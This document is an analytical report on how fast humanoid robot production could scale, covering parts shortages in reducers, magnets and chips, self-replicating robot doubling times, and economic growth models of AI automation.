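Most other parts are plentiful. Factories make about 7 billion cameras a year, 31 billion tiny motion and pressure sensors, tens of billions of bearings and 2 billion kWh of batteries. A million humanoids would need less than 0.1% of those cameras. At 2 kWh per robot, current battery output would supply a billion robots a year. A comment under Todd's post suggests that a billion robots would need ten times the world's lithium, but this seems to assume a much larger battery.

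Current production is well below all these limits. The 100,000 humanoids that the Chinese authorities expect the country to make in 2026 would take only a fifth of the world's present output of planetary reducers. But Tesla's Fremont line is designed to make a million robots a year, which would take twice that output if each Optimus used as many reducers as the robot in the parts list.

### Why gears and screws are hard to make

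Makers of precision reducers work to tolerances of micrometres. They need dedicated machine tools and measuring equipment, and new production has to pass long qualification tests, according to McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins*. A small group of companies, including Harmonic Drive of Japan and Leaderdrive of China, makes most strain-wave gears.

McKinsey ranks the risks differently from Denain and Rivière. It considers strain-wave gears harder to scale up than cycloidal reducers, which more industries use, and planetary roller screws riskier still because they have few suppliers, long lead times and few substitutes. It is also concerned about six-axis force sensors, which need careful individual calibration that suppliers have barely automated. Both rankings can be right, because Denain and Rivière compare what the world makes now, while McKinsey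 focuses more on how quickly suppliers could make more. In a long surge, reducers could run short first, but the shortage of roller screws could last longer.

China also depends on imports for some of these parts. Three companies, Schaeffler of Germany and THK and NSK of Japan, supply 90% of the special ball screws that robots use for precise positioning, according to *Embodied AI* (2026), a report by MERICS, a German research institute that studies China.

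### Why the real limit could be lower or higher

The ceilings are too high in one respect, because other buyers will still need reducers. An industrial robot arm has up to seven driven joints. If each joint has one reducer, the 570,000 arms made in 2025 used up to 4 million reducers, nearly a quarter of world output across the three types. Quadruped robots also use reducers. If each has four planetary reducers, as the table implies, they took about 11% of that type's output in 2025.

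Spare parts would also use up some of the supply of components. Sebastian Reitelshöfer, a robotics researcher at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg, says that key components of some Chinese humanoids can wear out after a few weeks of heavy use, according to Deutsche Wirtschafts Nachrichten's *70.000 Dollar für eine Hand* (2026). If every robot needed one replacement set of gears during its life, the same gear supply would eventually support only half as many new robots.

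However, suppliers can expand. Reducers need no clean rooms, and their tolerances are about a thousand times looser than those of computer chips. Output is low today partly because nobody has ordered more. McKinsey describes a standoff in which suppliers will not pay for high-volume production lines until orders arrive, while robots stay too expensive for large orders until those lines exist. A large enough jump in demand would lead suppliers to build them.

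Chinese suppliers already show signs of responding. EYOU Robot, a Shanghai company that makes complete robot joints, sold 95,000 in 2025 and expects to ship more than a million in 2026, according to Global Times' *Mature component ecosystem fuels China's robotics boom* (2026). The forecast is the company's own, made at a trade show, and a million joints would equip only about 25,000 humanoids at 40 joints each. But an expected tenfold rise in one year suggests that at least joint assembly can grow quickly. Denain and Rivière think it reasonable to expect world reducer output to double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 even without a demand shock, in line with suppliers' current plans.

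Robot makers can also design around a shortage. In *The robot boom has a magnet problem*, Alden, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, points out that many Chinese humanoids use large, high-torque motors with very little gearing. This design needs fewer precision reducers but bigger magnets. Western humanoids tend to have smaller motors and more gearing, but Alden argues that precision reducers do not limit the Western supply chain.

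That may be true at today's volumes, but it is harder to believe at the volumes analysts expect. J.P. Morgan forecasts that US factories will make 300,000 to 400,000 humanoids in 2030, according to The Standard's *US humanoid robot production could hit 400,000 by 2030* (2026). With six planetary reducers each, 400,000 robots would use 80% of the world's current reducer output. The bank lists actuators, which usually contain a reducer, as one of the industry's few current bottlenecks, along with hands, "the brain" and production capacity.

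All of these figures are rough. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, told the US government that estimates of demand for robot parts are inherently speculative, because robots have no standard parts list and companies rarely publish what they buy. Denain and Rivière think their output figures for screws, sensors and servo motors are probably too low.

### Dexterous hands

Hands could change the calculation more than any other design choice. The robot in Denain and Rivière's parts list has simple hands. They put Tesla's current design at about 50 actuators per hand, and estimate that the number of reducers per robot could triple or more if much of the industry adopted similar hands. McKinsey gives Optimus 28 actuators in the body and 25 in each hand. Even on this lower count, Optimus has 78 actuators, compared with 22 reducers in the robot with simple hands.

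If every finger actuator needed its own strain-wave gear, 50 more gears per robot would cut the number of humanoids that gear production could support from 1 million a year to about 190,000, and 100 more would cut it to about 110,000. Finger gears are also much smaller than those in other joints, so existing production lines may not be able to make them.

Reported prices for robot hands vary so widely that it is hard to judge from them how scarce good hands are. A study by the Fraunhofer institute IPA and the consultancy P3 puts the price of a hand with 24 joints at more than $70,000, making it the most expensive component of a humanoid. Industry insiders told Global Times that high-end hands now cost around 10,000 yuan, or about $1,500. These are presumably very different products, and neither source shows how long the cheaper hands last in a factory.

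But many early jobs do not need such hands. Robots can move boxes and do some light manufacturing with simple grippers, and better software has often made up for crude hardware. A rapid increase would therefore probably start with robots that have basic hands, leaving more delicate manual work to people for longer.

### Rare-earth magnets

Strong, compact motors need magnets made of neodymium, iron and boron. Most of the rare-earth content is neodymium and praseodymium, and small amounts of dysprosium or terbium help the magnets withstand heat. Alden estimates that a humanoid contains 2 to 4.5 kg of these magnets, with about 0.9 kg of neodymium and praseodymium and 35 to 79 grams of dysprosium. Nandi (2026) similarly estimates in *Material Demand Shapes Robot and Drone Manufacturing* that a million humanoids a year would add about 1,000 tonnes of neodymium and praseodymium to demand, or about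 1 kg per robot.

Making ten million humanoids a year would take about a tenth of the neodymium and praseodymium sold worldwide in 2024 and about 12% of the dysprosium and terbium. Dividing total supply by the amount in each robot, as for reducers, gives a ceiling of 80 to 95 million humanoids a year, at least 160 times the ceiling for planetary reducers. For now, electric cars use far more of these elements than humanoids do. Alden calculates that the electric cars sold in 2025 contained as much dysprosium and terbium as 26 million humanoids would.

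Robot makers outside China are in a much worse position. Non-Chinese refineries produce enough neodymium and praseodymium for about 8.7 million robots a year if robot makers bought all of it, but they produce negligible amounts of dysprosium and terbium. McKinsey notes that Musk has said magnet shortages affected Optimus production.

In April 2025, China began requiring licences to export seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, and related magnets. That requirement stayed in force when China suspended a wider set of controls that November, according to Antena 3's *China suspendă mai multe restricții în exportul de pământuri rare* (2025). The wider controls would have required companies in other countries to get Chinese permission to export products with more than 0.1% Chinese rare-earth content. The suspension now runs until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China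 extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The US–China trade truce expires the same day, according to Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), though the two governments are negotiating an extension.

Engineers have some ways to use less rare-earth material. Motors with ferrite magnets are about 30% heavier for the same torque, which is tolerable in most joints but awkward in hands. Motors without permanent magnets use power and heat up whenever a joint holds still, so they suit cars better than robots. Smaller motors with more gearing need less magnet material but more reducers, so a maker short of both magnets and reducers has less room to design around either shortage.

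Magnets are therefore unlikely to limit world production before it reaches tens of millions of robots a year. But magnet supply could easily determine which countries make the robots, and tighter controls would push more production into China.

### Chips

Most humanoid makers buy a standard computer module for perception, balance and movement, usually from Nvidia's Jetson series. McKinsey sees no shortage of these modules. The difficulty is combining them with dozens of motor controllers into a system that reacts quickly and meets safety rules. Chinese makers also depend heavily on Nvidia. US export controls have not focused on this type of chip, but MERICS warns that they could as the chips become more powerful.

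Larger AI models could control robots from data centres, which has led to a dispute about whether chip production would limit the whole expansion. The dispute began in response to Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), which uses data on what US industries buy from each other to estimate how fast a fully automated economy could grow. Binder assumes that matching a human brain takes 1 petaflop per second (a million billion calculations per second). A server with eight AI chips delivers about 30 times that, so it could run 30 robots continuously. Including its share of the data centre's cost, the server costs about $425,000, or $14,000 per robot, roughly half of what Binder assumes for the robot's body. Ten million robots would need about 2.7 million chips.

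A reader objected that doubling advanced chip output every year would be very hard with current technology, and that chips were plausibly the main obstacle to doubling the economy's machines and buildings. Binder (djbinder) replied that chips are a small part of the capital an economy needs, and that a larger chip industry can make up for long lead times. In the model's fastest-growing economy, data centres account for 0.5% of output and all electronics for 6.4%.

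One reader doubted that more money could expand an industry as complex as chipmaking fast enough, and suggested that chips might become the bottleneck after the fourth doubling, if not at the first. Another thought the problem might be confined to the most advanced chips, and that production of simpler ones could grow much more easily.

Part of the disagreement is about timing. Binder's model describes an economy that already has the right mix of industries for rapid growth, which Binder distinguishes from growth that starts with today's factories. Also, a shortage of a part can stop production even if the part is a small share of output, as reducers show. For the first years of a robot boom, the question of which parts would limit an increase seems more relevant than Binder's.

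*Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing* argues that the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines needed to make the most advanced chips would be a bottleneck. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, with lead times of 12 to 18 months. ASML depends on specialised suppliers, so its output would rise slowly even if AI did all the engineering and planning. This argument assumes that there are no humanoid robots to help, which is reasonable early in a surge but not later.

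The amount of computing each robot needs matters even more. Plausible estimates of the computing needed to match a brain span four orders of magnitude. At a thousand times Binder's figure, each robot's share of the data centres would cost $14 million, and chips would be by far the main limit. Binder accepts that such costs could slow growth a lot, but expects them to fall quickly. Binder also allows that the model could miss a chip bottleneck, because it groups chips into a larger sector.

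On the central estimate, a shortage of chips should not prevent production of the first few million robots. Robot owners would compete with every other user of AI for chips, but they could afford high prices, since a server that replaces more than a hundred workers would recover its cost in about a week.

### How many humanoids could the world make by 2030?

Denain and Rivière apply the limits on parts and factories to their scenario of a demand shock at the end of 2027. The growth rates and doubling times below would take production from the starting rate of 200,000 humanoids a year to each level by the end of 2030.

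| Humanoids a year, end of 2030 | Denain and Rivière's judgement | Annual growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5–3 million | Clearly achievable | 95–145% | 9–12 months |
| 5–10 million | Plausible if reducer output expands aggressively and factories open on time | 190–270% | 6–8 months |
| Above 15 million | Unlikely; needs unusual luck and probably simple hands | over 320% | under 6 months |

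The range they call clearly achievable involves no acceleration from the nine-month doubling time before the shock. They are cautious partly because factories take time to build and partly because they expect parts shortages to ease only after the first year or so.

The forecast depends heavily on how fast reducer output grows. If output quadruples by 2030, as Denain and Rivière expect without a shock, it will support about 2 million humanoids a year. They think a shock could raise output 10- to 30-fold, enough for 5 to 15 million, but this is an untested judgement about what suppliers could do under pressure. Output would have to grow by 115% to 210% a year for three years. Several wartime industries grew that fast, though with government backing.

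Other robots face looser limits. Quadrupeds need fewer small precision gears, which is partly why Denain and Rivière's central estimate for them is 8 to 15 million a year by the end of 2030. Drones need few specialised factories, and Denain and Rivière consider 100 to 200 million achievable and 300 to 500 million ambitious but physically possible.

The scenario assumes unlimited demand and money but otherwise ordinary conditions, with human engineers, managers and workers running the factories and no superintelligence directing them. It mostly leaves out robots that help make more robots. Denain and Rivière expect such robots to speed up factory building and parts production only after the first few waves of capable machines are at work.

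## How quickly could robots double if they built more robots?

If robots could do every job involved in making robots, their number might double about once a year at first. This is the best-known estimate, and it assumes today's machinery and plenty of capable AI to direct it. Later doublings would probably be faster, because robots would get cheaper to make. Estimates of doubling times of weeks or days either leave out part of what robots need or depend on technology that nobody has built.

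### Why growth would change

A company that wants to expand today can buy more machines, but they are of little use without more workers to run them, and workers can't be manufactured. Rich economies therefore build few extra machines. Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment, according to *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026).

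If robots can do all the work, including building more robots, then twice as many robots and machines can produce twice as many new ones each year, so growth compounds until something runs short. A few remaining human jobs would not prevent this at first. Binder points out that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more people, because people freed from the other tasks could do the remaining one.

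A humanoid needs gearboxes, magnets and chips from different plants, and those plants need steel, copper, electricity and machine tools, so no single robot would copy itself. Carl Feynman (2024), in *It's time for a self-reproducing machine*, even calls the entire economy the smallest technological system that can reproduce itself. Any estimate of the doubling time for self-building robots therefore has to include the mines, power stations and parts factories as well.

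Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar named this process the industrial explosion in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), an essay for Forethought, which researches the effects of advanced AI. A reader objected that mines take far too long to open. Finding and assessing a deposit usually takes over a decade, and planning and construction take about four more years. One of the two writers replied that a three-year construction time does not force a three-year doubling time. If robots double every year, their owners can start eight times as many mines in each three-year cycle as in the one before. That is correct, but the owners would have to start those mines well before they needed the ore, and the robots and materials they committed would produce nothing until the mines opened.

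### A tenfold gain from human workers

Davidson and Hadshar expect an industrial explosion to begin with AI directing human workers. Robots would then gradually take over physical work, until autonomous factories could make everything needed to build more of them. The final stage would be nanotechnology, in which machines far too small to see build larger objects.

AI could start by directing human workers, because this needs no new hardware. Workers might wear phones with cameras and microphones, so that an AI could watch them work, suggest improvements and coordinate thousands of people on one project. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold. They multiply factors of 2 for more productive workers, 3 for better-run firms and 2 for office workers moving into manual jobs, then round 12 down to 10.

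Some evidence supports the first two factors. In two studies of mostly manual jobs, workers three standard deviations above the mean, or about the best one in a thousand, produced 1.6 to 1.9 times the average. Firms two standard deviations above the mean were 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive as average firms.

If the tenfold gain took five years, physical output would grow by 58% a year, nearly twice the threshold for explosive growth, even before robots had built anything. But a factor of ten looks too high. One reader pointed out that manual workers already far outnumber office workers worldwide, so moving people out of offices could not double the manual workforce. Without that doubling, the gain is sixfold at most. A sixfold gain would still require six times as much steel and electricity, or much less waste, and better instructions can't make a press or a furnace run six times as fast.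 Another critic thought the estimate too low, because the best workers may be many times better than the average in ways that standard measures miss.

### Estimating from what factories produce

Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate how fast robots could double at the start of the autonomous stage. In the method they trust more, they estimate how quickly today's factories and machines could produce their own value in new factories and machines. A factory worth $1 billion that adds $1 billion of value a year could in principle copy itself in a year. If it added $0.5 billion a year, it would need two years.

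US manufacturers had about $5.4 trillion of physical capital in 2022 and added about $2.6 trillion of value:

5.4 / 2.6 = 2.1 years

The essay gives both figures in billions, but they must be in trillions. Manufacturing value added was $2.68 trillion in 2022, according to the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross Domestic Product* (2024). US hotels and restaurants alone had almost $1 trillion of buildings and equipment that year, according to CEIC's *United States NIPA 2023*, which reproduces the bureau's data on capital. The error doesn't affect the result, because the ratio is the same.

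Strictly, 2.1 years is how long the original factories would take to produce output worth as much as they are. If each new factory also started producing as soon as it was finished, capital would grow at a continuous rate of 2.6 / 5.4 = 0.48 per year and double in about 17 months. Construction delays would lengthen the doubling time.

Davidson and Hadshar start from a doubling time of two years. Two factors would lengthen it, because complex factories often take more than a year to build and the calculation ignores the cost of labour, which is very roughly half the total. They think running factories day and night would more than offset both. They also expect superhuman AI management to shorten the doubling time by a factor of 2 to 4, which brings it to a year or less.

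That last adjustment affects the estimate most, and it is a judgement about AI managers that nobody has yet been able to test. The data alone give a doubling time closer to two years. The method also leaves out the capital of industries that supply manufacturers, such as mining and electricity. Power stations need a lot of capital for each dollar of output, so including them would probably lengthen the doubling time.

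Another reader argued that cheap robot labour would make energy, land and raw materials scarce and expensive. One author replied that the method already accounts for the cost of materials, and that new mines and substitutes have historically made up for depleted mines. This is a fair answer for slow growth, but suppliers have never had to double world production of most materials every year.

### Estimating from payback

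The other method is to calculate how long a humanoid robot would take to earn what it cost to build. Davidson and Hadshar imagine robots that can do any physical job as well as a person. A US manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night would work three times as many hours, and with expert AI direction it might be twice as productive per hour, so its work would be worth 6 × $40,000 = $240,000 a year. If it costs $100,000 to make, it would pay for itself in five months.

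They don't believe that robots could double that fast. The $100,000 covers the use of existing factories, whose owners spread the cost of buildings and machines over perhaps ten years. If the number of robots doubled every year, most of the factories would have to be new, and their owners would have to recover the cost in about one year instead of ten. Building factories faster would also cost more, and to double robot numbers in five months, companies would have to build them in weeks instead of the one to two years it takes now.

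The doubling time depends on how much of a robot's price pays for new factories and machines. Suppose the whole $100,000 pays for factories and machines normally written off over ten years, and robots double every T years. Each robot then effectively costs $100,000 × 10/T and earns $240,000 × T before the next doubling. The cost and earnings are equal when T is about 2 years. If factories and machines make up only 30% of the price, T is about 15 months. These estimates fit Davidson and Hadshar's adjusted range of one to two years. They then assume that half of a robot's cost pays for human thinking, such as engineering and management, which AI could do almost for free. This halves the range, to about a year or less.

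Running costs would also lengthen the first robots' payback time. Todd estimates that the AI controlling a humanoid might at first cost $10 an hour, or about $88,000 for a year of continuous work, and that annual maintenance might cost a third of the robot's price. After those costs, a $100,000 robot would earn about $119,000 a year, and its payback time would double to ten months. Todd expects the AI cost to become negligible within six years, because the computing that AI systems need for the same work falls by about two-thirds each year.

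The essay's main text gives an initial doubling time "on the order of a year", but its appendix ends with "a few years". One to two years seems easier to defend than anything shorter, because both methods get below a year only by assuming a large boost from AI. The early doublings could still be faster, since people would still be helping to make robots and companies could convert existing factories before building new ones.

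### Would cheaper robots double faster?

Prices for humanoids already range from about $3,000 to more than $100,000. Unitree sells its child-sized G1 for around $13,500, and Tesla reportedly aims for $20,000 for Optimus, according to Binder. None of these machines can yet do a factory worker's full job, so their prices show only what the hardware might cost. Goldman Sachs found that robot costs had recently fallen by 40% in a year, twice as fast as it had forecast.

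Todd projects the cost of humanoid robots with a learning curve. Each doubling of solar panel production cut costs by about 20%. If humanoids follow the same pattern, starting at $100,000 each and 10,000 robots, ten doublings would multiply production by about 1,000 and reduce the cost per robot to $100,000 × 0.8^10, or about $10,700. But estimates for other industries range from 5% to 40% per doubling, which would put the cost per robot after ten doublings anywhere from about $60,000 to $600. Todd thinks $2,000 is eventually plausible, since a humanoid contains about a tenth as much material as a car.

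A $10,000 robot that lasted three years would cost about 40 cents an hour, or 80 cents with maintenance. Electricity would add about 3 cents. At such prices, employers would want far more robots than factories could supply.

The table shows how quickly robots would pay for themselves at different costs, ignoring running expenses. The last row combines Todd's figure for the cost of a robot with Davidson and Hadshar's figure for the value of its work.

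| Source of the robot's cost | Cost | Value of a year's work | Payback time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and Hadshar | $100,000 | $240,000 | 5 months |
| Binder | $30,000 | $260,000 | 6 weeks |
| Todd, after ten doublings | $10,000 | $240,000 | 2 weeks |

Robots can pay for themselves much faster than the economy doubles. In Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, robots repay their cost in six weeks, but the economy takes about a year to double. Even if labour were free, the economy would grow only slightly faster, because factories, machines and power stations would still take time to reproduce.

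The owner of one early robot can spend its earnings on another because the existing economy can supply the parts. If every owner tried this at once, they would bid up the price of gearboxes without getting many more robots. Payback time also depends on valuing a robot's work at human wages, which would fall once robots were plentiful. So a short payback time is good evidence that investors would want to fund an expansion, but it is weak evidence about how fast the expansion could go.

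### How learning shortens later doublings

If the technology stayed the same and nothing ran short, the number of robots would keep doubling at the same pace. If robots and the machines that make them came to cost half as much to produce, the same resources would make twice as many, and the growth rate would double. Davidson and Hadshar collected estimates of how many doublings of production it takes to halve costs. The estimates are 1 to 2.5 for hardware industries, 2 to 10 for energy industries, and about 3 for the economy as a whole, almost the same as Todd's estimate of a 20% cost reduction per doubling. They have no reliable figure for robots but think 1 to 5 is likely.

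The table shows what this range implies if the first doubling takes a year and each later one is shorter by a constant factor.

| Doublings needed to halve costs | Fourth doubling takes | Sixth doubling takes | Time to grow 64-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 weeks | 11 days | 2 years |
| 3 | 6 months | 4 months | 3.6 years |
| 5 | 8 months | 6 months | 4.4 years |
| No learning | 12 months | 12 months | 6 years |

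Learning therefore matters less at first than one might expect, since robots would multiply 64-fold in six years even without it. It matters far more later. If costs halved with every three doublings, the number of robots would become infinite in just under five years, so the pattern must break down at some point.

To check whether robot numbers would hit a limit first, Davidson and Hadshar calculated that 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth could power 100 trillion humanoids if each used as little energy as a person. That is a billion times the number made by then. Extrapolating learning curves to that number gives a final doubling time between a few days and less than a second. The sub-second figure is absurd, and that is a good reason not to rely on the estimate of a few days either, since both come from the same extrapolation.

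There are also nearer-term problems. The figure for the whole economy relates costs to total research spending rather than to units produced, so it applies only if total spending on robot research doubles whenever the number of robots does. The learning also has to reach the entire network. Humanoid production can double many times in a few years because it starts so small, but the world has been making steel and power stations for over a century, so several doublings of robot production would barely add to the total experience of making them. Davidson and Hadshar accept that one type of equipment that was hard to improve could hold everything back if nobody found an alternative.

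One reader thought the curves were too pessimistic because a superintelligence would learn more from each robot than human engineers do. One author replied that learning ten times as much per robot would bring a sudden gain, after which costs would fall along the same curve. The reader answered that good engineers often get right the first time what others reach only by long trial and error, and the author agreed that such gains could be very large. Data on human industries can't settle how much a superintelligence would gain this way.

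### Could robots double in days or weeks?

Davidson and Hadshar base their estimate of the fastest possible doubling time on animals. In ideal conditions, a pair of fruit flies can become about 200 adults in eight days, doubling in little more than a day on average. Rats can double in about six weeks. Both animals have brains and can respond to their surroundings, so Davidson and Hadshar conclude that self-reproducing machines might eventually double in days or weeks.

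However, animals are a poor model for a whole industry. Flies and rats eat food that other organisms have already made, while a robot industry would have to mine copper and build power lines. A rat population would double much more slowly if it had to grow its own food.

Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, compared 126 species and nine real or proposed self-replicating machines. They found that copying time rises with the fourth root of mass, so something 10,000 times heavier takes about ten times as long. Machines a metre or more across would need months or years. A replicating lunar factory that NASA studied in the early 1980s, for example, would have weighed 100 tonnes and taken a year. However, most of the machines existed only on paper, and the trend can't be right for very large systems. It implies that a million-tonne industrial complex would take a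 century to copy, but many crews can build different parts of it at once.

Smaller machines might be faster. Feynman designed a metal shed about a metre across, called an Autofac, which would contain a 30 cm robot and a miniature machine shop. Feynman estimates its copying time as follows:

1. A human machinist would need about a year to build a full-size machine shop.
2. Tools at a fifth of normal size work five times as fast, because their parts move at the same speed over shorter distances.
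3. The robot never rests, which makes it four times as fast again.
4. It is clumsier than a person, which doubles the time.

The resulting doubling time is 1/5 × 1/4 × 2 = 1/10 of a year, or about five weeks. At that rate, one Autofac would become a thousand in one year and a billion in three years.

But an Autofac would at first need outside supplies of steel, electricity and a "starter pack" of electronics, lubricant and other parts. Steel would be 92% of the weight, and later generations could build their own steel mills and windmills, but every new machine would still need a starter pack from outside. A critic replied that most of the effort in making a machine goes into the parts in the starter pack, even though they weigh little. The industries that supplied them would also have to double every five weeks, and chip factories can't shrink to a fifth of their size to speed up. A five-week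 doubling time is therefore plausible only for a small workshop supplied by a much larger economy.

Other critics thought Davidson and Hadshar's maximum was too slow. One questioned whether evolution had found the fastest possible way to reproduce, and another suggested growing masses of small, fast-breeding organisms and merging them into large living robots. Some expected a superintelligence to skip humanoids and go straight to nanotechnology. Freitas and Merkle think molecular-scale machines could copy themselves in around 1,000 seconds. These ideas may be possible, but no one has built such a machine, so they can't support a forecast for robots made of metal and plastic.

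Energy sets a firmer limit on doubling time. A solar panel now takes about a year to generate the energy used to make it, and one reader argued that a solar-powered robot economy could not double much faster than that. The exact limit is ln 2 times this period, or about eight months. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* (2026) examines how far better engineering could lower it. Today's panels are heavy because they have to last for decades. In an economy that doubles every few months, they would need to last only a year, so they could be thin plastic films that robots unroll on the ground. With batteries and 1,000 km of power lines, such a system could generate the energy used to make it in about ten days. After accounting for the energy needed to build the factories and for transport delays, Binder finds that the system could double in ten days to a month.

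Physics therefore does not seem to rule out doubling in weeks, at least for energy. But the design assumes decades of engineering advances and includes solar cells that no company yet makes on a large scale. Binder also thinks that robots, vehicles and chips could be harder to speed up than energy, because they need longer supply chains and more complex manufacturing.

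## Why do economists' growth models give such different answers?

Estimates of how fast the number of robots could double start from factories and machines, whereas economists model the output of a whole economy. Their estimates of AI's effect range from less than 0.1 percentage points of extra growth a year to output that heads for infinity within six years. Economists at both ends of this range use much the same equations, but they disagree about how many tasks machines will take over, how soon, and how much the tasks left to people would hold back the rest of the economy.

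### Why more machines alone don't keep growth going

In the standard model, output Y comes from capital K, labour L and the level of technology T:

Y = T × K^(1/3) × L^(2/3)

The exponents, 1/3 for capital and 2/3 for labour, roughly match the shares of income that go to owners of capital and to workers. Doubling capital and labour together doubles output. Doubling capital without adding workers multiplies output by only 2^(1/3), an increase of about 26%. A second doubling of capital adds another 26% but takes twice as many new machines as the first.

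Machines also wear out. Suppose that people invest 20% of output and that 5% of capital wears out each year, as Jones and Tonetti assume in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026). Capital then grows until it is worth four years of output. At that point, investment only just replaces what wears out, and growth stops unless technology improves or the workforce grows. Investing a larger share of output would make the economy richer, but growth would stop again at a larger stock of capital. Since about 1900, better technology has kept output per person in the richest countries growing at about 2% a year.

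### When machines can do the work

If machines could do everything that workers do, output would be proportional to capital, Y = A × K, where A is the output that each dollar of capital produces in a year. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, describe A as the number of machines a machine can build per year. If s is the savings rate and d is the share of capital that wears out each year, the economy grows at a continuous rate of

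g = s × A − d

Jones and Tonetti start their simulations with capital worth 2.5 years of output, so A is 1 / 2.5 = 0.4. With the same savings and wear as before, g is 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.05 = 0.03, or 3% a year. An economy that no longer needs workers can therefore keep growing without new technology, but it won't necessarily grow fast. Fast growth requires owners to invest more of what the economy produces, or each dollar of capital to produce more.

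| Savings rate | Output per dollar of capital | Continuous growth rate | Annual growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $0.40 | 0.03 per year | 3% | 23 years |
| 50% | $0.40 | 0.15 per year | 16% | 4.6 years |
| 20% | $1.00 | 0.15 per year | 16% | 4.6 years |
| 50% | $1.00 | 0.45 per year | 57% | 18 months |
| 50% | $2.00 | 0.95 per year | 159% | 9 months |

Cheap artificial workers could greatly raise output per dollar of capital. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, model investors who can buy either machines or AI workers, while technology stays the same. They find that annual growth exceeds 30% if an AI worker costs no more than s^(10/7) × $150,000, where s is the savings rate. They estimate that enough computing to match a human brain costs about $15,000. At that cost, 30% growth would require a savings rate of about 20%. Western countries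 have historically saved about that much, and China, Japan and Singapore considerably more. Growth of 30% at a 20% savings rate implies that each dollar of capital produces about $1.50 a year, nearly four times as much as in Jones and Tonetti's starting economy.

However, the $15,000 covers only computing. With Binder's figures of $30,000 for a robot's body and $14,000 for its share of a server, Erdil and Besiroglu's formula requires a savings rate of about 42%. If the robot worked around the clock and replaced three people, the cost per person replaced would fall to about $15,000, and a savings rate of 20% would again be enough. But the formula assumes that far less than 30% of the equipment wears out each year, and robots that last three years, as in Todd's cost estimate, would violate that assumption.

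The model also makes it easy to use workers in place of machines. Erdil and Besiroglu put the US capital stock at $70 trillion and the workforce at 165 million. Replacing every worker with a $44,000 robot would cost about $7 trillion and add only a tenth to the capital stock. But if the robots did the same work as the people had, with the same machines, output would not change, and growth at a 20% savings rate would be about 2% a year. To reach 30% growth, a much larger robot workforce would have to get far more out of each factory, or owners would have to invest most of what the economy produced. Owners might well invest that much. Trammell and Korinek note that returns on capital would be high and that income would move from wage earners to owners, who save more of it, but they add that savings could also fall.

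The economist Robin Hanson built an early model of this kind in 2001. As Erdil and Besiroglu summarise it, machines at first do only the jobs where their advantage over people is greatest, and later do most jobs. Annual growth rises from 4.3% to about 40%, roughly the rate at which Hanson assumed computing capacity would improve. The model therefore depends on machines getting better or cheaper each year as well as more numerous.

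Trammell and Korinek build on Hanson's model to study growth when land and other natural resources are fixed. Less than 5% of income now goes to these resources, and this share is not noticeably rising. In their model, long-run growth equals the growth rate of technology divided by the share of income that does not go to capital. If technology improves by 1% a year and 33% of income goes to capital, output grows by about 1.5% a year (1 / 0.67). If machines replace all workers and 95% of income goes to capital, the same 1% improvement produces growth of 20% a year (1 / 0.05). Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating production alone would raise growth dramatically, whereas automating research alone might not.

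The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) objects that if returns to capital diminish even slightly in such models, growth without new technology eventually fades. That is true in the very long run, but it matters less over the first few doublings. If output rises with K^0.95 instead of K, a thousandfold increase in capital reduces output per dollar of capital by only 29%.

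### When AI also does the research

Technology improves steadily or not at all in these models. If AI could also do research, a larger economy could pay for more researchers, whose ideas would make the economy even larger.

Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, argues that a feedback loop sped up growth for most of history: more ideas raised output, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. World output first grew faster than 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% in 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. Around 1880, people in richer countries began to have fewer children as their incomes rose, so extra output no longer produced extra researchers, and growth levelled off. AI systems could restore the loop if people could build them as fast as output allowed.

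A simple curve fitted to the historical data reaches infinite output by 2047. Davidson does not treat this as a forecast, and ancient output figures are rough, but the long record weakens the claim that growth can never speed up again. The economists in a survey that Davidson cites gave a 90% chance that average growth per person would stay below 5% this century, though they were not asked about AI. Davidson concludes that annual growth above 30% by 2100 is plausible but far from certain, and Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds at about even.

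Erdil and Besiroglu also show how strong the loop has to be for growth to accelerate. Suppose doubling research spending eventually improves technology by a factor of 2^r, and doubling capital raises output by a factor of 2^β. Doubling both then multiplies output by 2^(r+β), which is more than double if r + β is greater than 1. In that case each round of investment is larger relative to the last, and growth accelerates. They take r to be about 0.32, from data on US research, so growth accelerates if β is above about 0.68.

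The Foundation for American Innovation doubts that the estimate of 0.32 would hold, because the same data show research productivity halving every 13 years. The estimate already reflects that decline, so the decline alone doesn't refute the argument. But the estimate comes from an economy with human researchers, and nobody knows whether it would still apply if AI multiplied research effort a thousandfold.

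In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) divide research into sectors that help one another, such as AI software and computer chips. They use "explosive" for growth that keeps accelerating, rather than growth above 30%. Growth would become explosive if AI took over 13% of workers' tasks in every sector, and the long-run growth rate would double if it took over 8%. Automating a task in chip research has about ten times the effect of automating one in the production of final goods, because the returns to chip research have historically diminished much more slowly. In one simulation where AI does all software research and 5% of tasks elsewhere, output becomes infinite within six years.

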